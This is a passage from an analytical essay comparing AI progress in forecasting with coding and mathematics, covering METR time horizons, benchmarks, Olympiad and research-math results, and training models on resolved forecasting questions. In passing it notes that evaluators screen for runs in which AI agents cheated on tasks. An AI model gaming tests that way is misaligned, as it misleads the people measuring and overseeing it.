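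4. Could the AI see or look up a market price? If so, compare its score with what copying that price would have earned.
5. Did both sides' forecasts get the same averaging and statistical adjustments?
6. How large a difference could the test have missed? A tie on a few dozen questions is compatible with a clear win for either side.
7. How many AI systems did the researchers test before they reported the best one?
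8. Do the questions resemble the decisions for which someone wants to use the AI?

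## Comparing the pace with coding and mathematics

The best forecasting systems became roughly as accurate as elite human forecasters between April and July 2026. Whether that was early or late depends on what AI could do in coding and mathematics by then.

### Coding since 2023

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures coding ability with a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the number:

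1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years' experience on average. For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear success criteria that software can check, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
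3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. It finds an 80% horizon the same way.

If t is the human time for a task and H is the 50% horizon, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^β)

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The forum user tdko reports in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

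The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
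|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 | 2023 | A few minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The 2023 figure comes from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer of METR's results. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has since grown faster, from 50 minutes to 12 hours in under a year. That is almost four doublings, or about one every three months.

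The 12-hour figure is uncertain, though. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The doubling time over that year was about four months if the true figure was 6 hours, and a little over two months if it was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but treats it as a sign that its author's earlier prediction of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 was too low.

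By May 2026 the measure was running out of hard tasks, and METR began warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

A standard software benchmark shows the same rise. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and runs the project's tests to see whether the model's fix works. When the benchmark came out in October 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems. By August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to tdko. The later score is on a subset that people had screened to remove unfair problems, which accounts for some of the increase but much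 less than half.

Use of AI for coding at work has followed. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that figure from an Anthropic securities filing. The figure measures how much of the code Claude typed. Claude's share of the thinking is smaller and much harder to measure, because Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review its work.

### Is coding progress speeding up?

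In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

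METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking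 only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump in spring 2026. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Well-specified tasks are the easiest kind for AI developers to improve on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up in three measures that lean heavily toward programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update gives that warning some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

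Even within software, AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. Nine months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's cleaner tasks.

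Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this comparison at 80% reliability and finds a much bigger gap. For September 1, 2026, Naam estimates the best models' benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from the Epoch index, not measured, and the ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models on both sides. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses.

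The exact ratio is unreliable, but the direction is right. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and someone who knows the codebase well would finish many of the same tasks faster.

### Mathematics since 2023

Human achievement in mathematics spans more levels than in coding or forecasting, and AI progressed through most of them in under four years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 at the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had reached the 70th. But GPT-4 scored only around the 10th percentile on the AMC 10, a contest for keen students aged about 16 and under. It could apply methods taught in school but was poor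 at problems that need an original idea.

The International Mathematical Olympiad consists of six problems that are too hard for most professional mathematicians to solve under time pressure. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold, but it needed up to three days for some problems, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary English and within the students' time limit. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. About 11% of the contestants reached that threshold, and five of them had perfect scores.

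Many people thought that research would be much harder for AI than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits expecting a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

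The first big result came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof, as The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

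By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a function uses polynomials to send each point in space to another point, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse it. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the function sends to the same place, which means that no function can reverse it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this one extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

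In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below any number x is never off by much more than the square root of x. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that every step was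 valid.

Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to say what AI can do alone. By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the setting and then steered the search toward a version where two ideas might combine. Claude contributed an essential suggestion near the end. An expert therefore chose the route, and making that choice is a large part of what people mean by judgment in mathematics.

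Progress on standardized problems was also much faster than forecasters expected. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished math problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress in AI forecasting accuracy did not surprise people who followed the trend line by as much.

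### Why the scores can't be divided into one another

These records don't support a statement such as "AI is improving at coding ten times as fast as at forecasting," because no such number exists. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why with a comparison to temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra capability. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, which a statement about speed requires.

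Take the two years between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025. On ForecastBench, the best difficulty-adjusted Brier score fell from 0.131 to 0.101, while the superforecasters stood at 0.081. Over the same period the time horizon went from a few minutes to about 50. Here are four correct descriptions of those changes:

- Forecasting error fell by 23%.
- AI closed 60% of its gap with the superforecasters.
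- The best score improved by 0.030.
- The time horizon grew roughly tenfold.

The size of each number depends on the scale, so comparing them is meaningless. Someone could make forecasting look slow by comparing 23% with tenfold, or fast by choosing the 60% instead.

The measures also have different limits. The lowest possible Brier score depends on how unpredictable the questions are, and nobody knows what it is. A time horizon has no upper limit. A list of solved mathematics problems isn't a scale, because mathematicians seldom hear about failed attempts and no fixed number of smaller theorems is equivalent to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

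The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the tenfold growth in time horizons during those years overstates the improvement. The growth from 50 minutes to 12 hours was in the harder range.

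Comparing acceleration raises the same problem. The best ForecastBench score improved by about 0.015 a year both before and after the middle of 2025, while Anthropic's index sped up by a factor of 1.9. Forecasting may not have accelerated, or the remaining error may be getting harder to remove, in which case a steady fall in Brier score could hide faster progress.

### When AI passed people in each field

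If each field has an ordinary human level and an elite one, the months when AI reached them can be compared across fields even when the scores can't. The dates for programming contests come from two OpenAI announcements. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) placed GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces and its successor o1 at the 89th. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from that year's world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

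| Field | Passed the typical person | Matched elite performers | Went beyond all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and Olympiad mathematics | By March 2023 | July 2025 | Not in July 2025, when five students had perfect scores |
| Research mathematics | By March 2023 | May 2026 | May to November 2026, on particular problems |
| Programming contests | September 2024 (typical competitor) | By September 2025 | September 2025, in one contest |
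| Professional software work | Before 2023, as most people can't program | Not shown | No |
| Forecasting, scaffolded systems | By October 2025 | April to July 2026 (statistical ties) | No |
| Forecasting, off-the-shelf models | Between July 2024 and October 2025 | Projected for about December 2026 to June 2027 | No |

For forecasting, this comparison uses the median forecast from ForecastBench's public survey to represent the typical person. That median is more accurate than most of the survey's respondents, so AI must have passed the typical individual before it passed the median.

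The entries for research mathematics need care because the last two columns describe nearly the same achievement. A new theorem is one that nobody had proved before, so the first AI result good enough to impress experts also goes beyond what anyone had managed on that problem. This doesn't mean that AI is a better mathematician than everyone alive. In forecasting, one bold prediction that comes true could be luck, so a system can show that it is better than all people only by winning on average over hundreds of questions.

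### The order in which AI reached the elite level

By the simplest comparison, mathematics came first, then programming contests, then forecasting. But the size of the gap depends on what counts as elite mathematics and which forecasting systems are included.

| Forecasting matched elite humans | Compared with Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Compared with the unit distance result (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
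| Scaffolded systems (April to July 2026) | 9 to 12 months later | 1 month earlier to 2 months later |
| Off-the-shelf models (projected, December 2026 to June 2027) | 17 to 23 months later | 7 to 13 months later |

Depending on the choice, forecasting arrived nearly two years after mathematics or slightly before it.

The top row is the fairer comparison. The Olympiad and unit distance results came from unreleased systems that AI companies had built or chosen to show what was possible, often with a great deal of computing time. An off-the-shelf model on ForecastBench gets one fixed prompt and can't look up the news, so comparing it with those systems exaggerates the lag in forecasting. The bottom row is still useful for judging when an ordinary chatbot subscription will provide good forecasts, though the wait may be shorter than it suggests because chatbots can usually search the web.

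The choice between columns is harder. Superforecasters are adults who have proved themselves over years against thousands of others, so they resemble leading research mathematicians more than gifted teenagers. But a forecasting tournament resembles an Olympiad in format, because someone else writes the questions and everyone answers them by a deadline. Research mathematicians spend years on one problem and often have to invent the question. The closest equivalent in forecasting would be noticing a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, which no tournament measures. The Olympiad therefore seems the better match for tournament forecasting, which gives a lag of about 9 to 12 months.

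Measured against the best people in each field, AI arguably reached the top of tournament forecasting before the top of professional software engineering. It has statistically tied with some of the best human forecasters, but no comparable evidence shows it matching the best engineers across their whole job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. AI is still far more useful in software than in forecasting, because a company can get a lot of value from code that is worse than its best engineer would write.

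### The time AI took to cross the human range

Forecasting looks much better if the question is how long AI took to get from the typical person's level to the elite one.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Typical SAT taker (by March 2023) | Olympiad gold (July 2025) | At least 28 months |
| Typical SAT taker (by March 2023) | Unit distance result (May 2026) | At least 38 months |
| Typical Codeforces competitor (September 2024) | Winning score in the university finals (September 2025) | About 12 months |
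| Public median on ForecastBench (July 2024 to October 2025) | Superforecasters, scaffolded systems (July 2026) | 9 to 24 months |

By this measure, AI moved through the human range faster in forecasting than in mathematics. This reflects the narrow range of human forecasting scores more than the speed of AI progress. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the median forecast from a survey of the public scored 52 in ForecastBench's first round. Superforecasters, who are among the best forecasters in the world, scored 62.

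The range of human ability in mathematics is very wide. A typical adult couldn't start most Olympiad problems, and most Olympiad medalists could work on the Riemann hypothesis all their lives without making progress. A system that improved steadily would take longer to cross this range than a narrower one.

The starting points also differ. Codeforces competitors have chosen to enter programming contests, so AI had already passed most people at coding before the 12 months began. For mathematics, March 2023 is only the latest possible start date, because GPT-3.5 was already above the typical SAT taker before then. Crossing times are therefore weak evidence about which ability is easier for AI, but better evidence of how little warning people get. In forecasting, AI went from "about as good as the public" to "about as good as the experts" in two years at most.

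### Where AI stands now

Compared with the best people, AI in December 2026 looks less advanced in forecasting than in mathematics or coding. Mathematicians have machine-checked proofs of results that had gone unproved for decades, or for 167 years in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. In programming contests, AI has beaten the best human team. In forecasting, the most recent comparisons on Metaculus and ForecastBench are ties. No result yet shows AI forecasting events that elite humans consistently miss.

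Some of that difference may come from how progress is measured. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unmistakable, but if superforecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, even a system with much better judgment would probably score about the same as they do.

The order of arrival is the most informative of these comparisons for using forecasting as an indicator of judgment, since the crossing times mostly reflect how much people differ in skill and the standings may reflect a ceiling. It suggests that tournament forecasting followed contest mathematics by about a year, which is long enough to matter if progress is speeding up. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI improves as much on well-specified tasks in 9 to 12 months as it used to in 17 to 23. At the 1.4 times that METR found across all developers, it improves as much in those 9 to 12 months as it used to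 in about 13 to 17. If forecasting stays the same number of months behind while coding and mathematics accelerate, AI will be able to do more and more by the time its forecasting catches up.

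## Why forecasting may improve differently from coding and mathematics

AI reached the elite human level in tournament forecasting roughly a year after it did so in contest mathematics. One likely reason is that developers can check code and proofs immediately but have to wait for the event to check a forecast. Another is luck, which makes a single outcome weak evidence of a forecast's quality and limits how accurate anyone can be. But forecasting may depend more on general progress in reasoning and search than on special training, in which case it should follow the rest of AI fairly closely. These explanations lead to different expectations for forecasting and for judgments whose results take even longer to appear.

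### Fast and slow answers

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), this works well where software can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Running a program's tests takes seconds, and developers who run out of problems can generate more.

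Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, places them in "a gray zone of verifiability." But *OpenForecaster*, a forum post about a forecasting model of the same name, estimates that training on real future events would mean waiting at least weeks for a useful signal.

Developers can avoid most of that wait by having the model forecast events that have already happened but are not in its training data. If the data ends in April, developers can ask for a forecast of a June election after the result is known and grade it immediately.

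The main limit is then the supply of questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people write the questions on prediction sites, so there are relatively few, and too many are about US politics. The researchers had one AI model write nearly 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles and another filter them down to about 52,000. Before the final cleaning, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers. Training a model on the uncleaned questions made it worse at forecasting.

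Forecasting questions also go out of date, because each new model has more recent training data, which may include the answers to last year's questions. Developers can write questions about newer events, but they can't increase the number of elections or wars.

### How training on resolved questions works

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on questions from Polymarket:

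1. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions that had resolved, and picked a random date for each between its opening and its scheduled close.
2. A search service supplied news headlines from before that date.
3. The model reasoned about the question and gave a probability, several times over.
4. Each forecast earned a reward equal to its Brier score with a minus sign in front, so smaller errors earned more.
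5. Training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely in future.
6. The model went through the questions once, in date order. On a second pass it could have memorized the outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

The fifth step can go wrong in a way that matters little in mathematics. A popular training method takes each forecast's reward, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. The division pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%. For example, if an event has an 80% chance, forecasts of 70% and 90% are equally far from the truth, but the division favors the 90% forecast on average.

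| | Brier score for 70% | Brier score for 90% | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (80% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90%, by 0.08 |
| Event does not happen (20% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 70%, by 0.32 |

Without the division, the two cases balance, because 0.8 × 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.32 both equal 0.064. The division makes a narrow win count as much as a wide one. Since the 90% forecast wins four times out of five, training then favors overconfidence.

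When Turtel and colleagues used the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but some answers were then gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team added penalties for both. In a later controlled test, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the division made a model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right.

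### Why one outcome is a noisy reward

Levy gives the example of asking whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is one in six, but if a six comes up, training gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100%.

The problem is just as real when both forecasts are sensible. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecast is 70% and the other 60%. If the event happens, the better forecast wins by 0.07 (0.09 to 0.16). If it doesn't, the better forecast loses by 0.13 (0.49 to 0.36). The average advantage is:

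0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

In this example, training rewards the worse forecast 30% of the time. The better forecast's average advantage is small compared with the variation in scores between questions, so an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level would require about 660 independent questions like this one. In coding, a single test run may be enough to find a bug.

Levy tried to measure the damage by adding randomness to school math problems. Levy took problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. If the answer was 40, for example, the answer key had a 40% chance of being "100" and a 60% chance of being "0".

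| What training rewarded | Answers correct after training |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the real answer | About 75% |
| Closeness to the random 0 or 100 | About 65% |
| Only the correct format | About 67.5% |

In most runs, the random answer key was worse than no answer key. This result probably exaggerates the problem, because Levy divided by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing that step and says that keeping it weakens the thesis's results on training with outcomes. The same caveat applies to another of Levy's experiments, in which models trained on real resolved questions came to answer 50% to every question.

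Levy had more success rewarding models for matching the current price on Polymarket's 512 busiest markets. A model can learn much more from a price of 70 cents than from a single "yes". Small models trained this way came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model is unlikely to surpass the crowd by imitating it. Also, when Levy supplied longer background summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

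### How much the training has helped

Through training, Turtel and colleagues improved their model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. This closed about two-fifths of the gap with the market price, which scored 0.151. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The best result also relied on 100,000 computer-generated questions and on combining seven forecasts. With the 10,000 real questions alone, the best score was 0.199.

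Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks by asking about each event on several dates before it resolved. Their model also did its own searches. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores are on a different scale, where giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. Training on only one date per event brought it to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging for using AI on questions that take longer to resolve.

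*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small trained model beat every leading model in its comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question, which requires no information, would have scored 0.25, slightly better than any of the models. The questions were hard, and the models couldn't see the market price, which scored 0.189. Seeing the price improved the scores of the models tested by 0.04 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training. Training did improve the model's calibration, reducing the average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

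Scoring rules can also train a model to avoid unlikely guesses, which leaves it of little use for spotting surprises. When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier score as the reward on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for naming the right answer cut this to about 4%.

Experiments in training models on resolved questions have mostly brought small models up to the level of larger ones that weren't trained this way. They don't show how much this training would improve the strongest models.

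### Gains from search and general reasoning

The best tournament systems seem not to have used such training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the most successful approach so far as an off-the-shelf model combined with software that gathers relevant information. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots, knew of no developers who had explicitly trained those models to forecast.

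Ye and colleagues tested where the accuracy comes from. They saved the articles that their model, GLM-4.5-Air, found before and after training, then gave them to several models that could not search.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
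| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Access to articles improved scores by 0.10 to 0.12. Training GLM to produce better probabilities from the same articles added about 0.06, and the trained model's better choice of articles added only 0.01 to 0.02. GPT-5.6 Terra did at least as well as the trained GLM without this training, so a developer could have gained about as much by switching to a better general model.

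This suggests that forecasting will keep improving as general models do, even if training on outcomes remains difficult. But better general models may not automatically be better forecasters. One 2026 paper is titled *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*.

Search may also let AI forecast with less of the judgment that people need. De Neufville still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. But he now considers such judgment less important to forecasting than he once did, since people often rely on it only because a full analysis would take too long. He says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For Metaculus Cup questions, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's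 PDFs and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans.

If he is right, equal accuracy doesn't imply equal judgment. An AI system could match superforecasters' accuracy by looking up far more information while being worse at weighing things that nobody can look up.

### The limit set by chance

Even a perfect forecaster can't reliably predict a coin toss. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, a perfect forecaster scores p(1 − p) on an event with true probability p, and an error in the forecast adds only the square of that error to the score. With p = 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. A forecaster who made this ten-point error on every question would score only about 5% worse than a perfect forecaster, so a large difference in skill can produce only a small difference in scores.

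What the gap between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench means depends on the best possible score, which is unknown. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. In the table, two hypothetical values for the best possible score are subtracted from each score. The typical miss, which is roughly how far forecasts were from the true probabilities, is the square root of the result.

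| Assumed best possible score | Superforecasters' avoidable error | GPT-4.5's avoidable error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 10 points and 18 points |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 20 points and 25 points |

In the first case, GPT-4.5 had nearly three times as much avoidable error as the superforecasters, who had little room to improve. In the second, it had only one and a half times as much, and both GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had a lot of room to improve.

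The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Suppose that, given all the public evidence, half of a set of events have a 90% chance and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who hasn't found the evidence that separates the two groups can do no better than answer 50% every time and score 0.25, and the outcomes will look like luck. Finding that evidence lowers the score to 0.09. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction formally, splitting a forecaster's avoidable error into the part caused by missing evidence and the part caused by turning the evidence it found into the wrong probability.

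A system that reads much more than people can in a week of research may avoid some of the error that they can't. The Bridgewater system's forecasts are evidence of this, because combining them with prices from busy markets was more accurate than using the prices alone, which suggests that even active traders had missed something.

More reading won't remove all uncertainty from a forecast. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that social and political prediction will likely remain less accurate than weather forecasting because governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain.

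### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

In April 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI can far surpass people at chess because human limits matter a great deal there, but that few real-world mental tasks are like this. In many other tasks, they think much of the error is "irreducible," meaning that it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

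AI's ties with the best human forecasters in 2026 fit this prediction, which is only that AI won't get far ahead of them, not that it won't catch up. AI has done especially well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but those results are mostly irrelevant to the prediction because the questions are not about geopolitics.

The prediction would be hard to disprove as written. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how large a meaningful lead is, and they concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Their prediction also concerns teams of people with "simple automated tools." If those tools included the best AI forecaster, the team could copy its answers and never fall behind. A fair test would use only geopolitical questions, give the human team ordinary search and statistical software but no AI forecasts, and specify in advance how large a lead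 counts as meaningful.

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were making a different argument about the limits of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

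Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but outcomes arrive slowly and are a noisy measure of skill. AI should therefore be better at forecasting than at open-ended research and worse at it than at coding or mathematics, which is roughly the case at the end of 2026. Unlike the argument about chance, this argument doesn't imply that AI will stop improving near the human level.

Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote on Astral Codex Ten in the summer of 2026 that he had thought about their prediction about forecasting longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. He calls it a great test case. If AI forecasting levels off at the top human level, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving past that level, he thinks people should expect AI to surpass humans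 at other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two, by about the summer of 2028.

That timetable is realistic if progress continues. Metaculus measured gains of 0.9 points a month for leading models, which would add up to about 11 points in a year. A lead that size over the Pros would be obvious in a single season of about 100 shared questions, even if scores were as noisy as last summer's. A plateau would take longer to confirm. If scores varied only as much as they did in spring, three seasons of ties would rule out a lead of more than about 2 points for either side.

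Alexander's inference is stronger if AI succeeds at forecasting than if it levels off. If AI clearly beats the best human teams on geopolitics, then people were not near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and claims that they are near the limit in other fields become less believable. But if AI levels off because the remaining error is chance, that is little evidence about research or engineering, since unpredictable world events don't make a proof more likely to fail.

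### What to expect for slower kinds of judgment

If slow feedback is the main obstacle, AI should be worse at judging a ten-year policy or a new line of research than at forecasting next month's events. Using past events helps much less here, because few ten-year policies have both started and finished since a recent model's training data ended. Developers also can't simply run more trials. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that learning about economic policy, for example, may require experiments on people, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale these up quickly.

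Noise makes this worse, because if it takes hundreds of similar questions to tell a 70% forecast from a 60% one, a handful of wars or financial crises is too few to tell which adviser was wiser. Developers could instead train models to agree with experts, much as Levy trained them to match market prices, but the resulting advice would tend to be only about as good as the experts'.

If progress comes mainly from general reasoning and search, the outlook is better, because a stronger model could give better advice on slow-resolving questions without being trained on their outcomes. The models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks in November are a reason for doubt. These models were already very good at coding and mathematics, so general progress had not improved every kind of judgment at the same rate.

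Chance limits forecasting more than it limits other parts of judgment. An AI adviser can keep getting better at finding options or noticing which question to ask long after its forecasts are as accurate as chance allows.

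## Testing whether forecasting accuracy carries over to judgment

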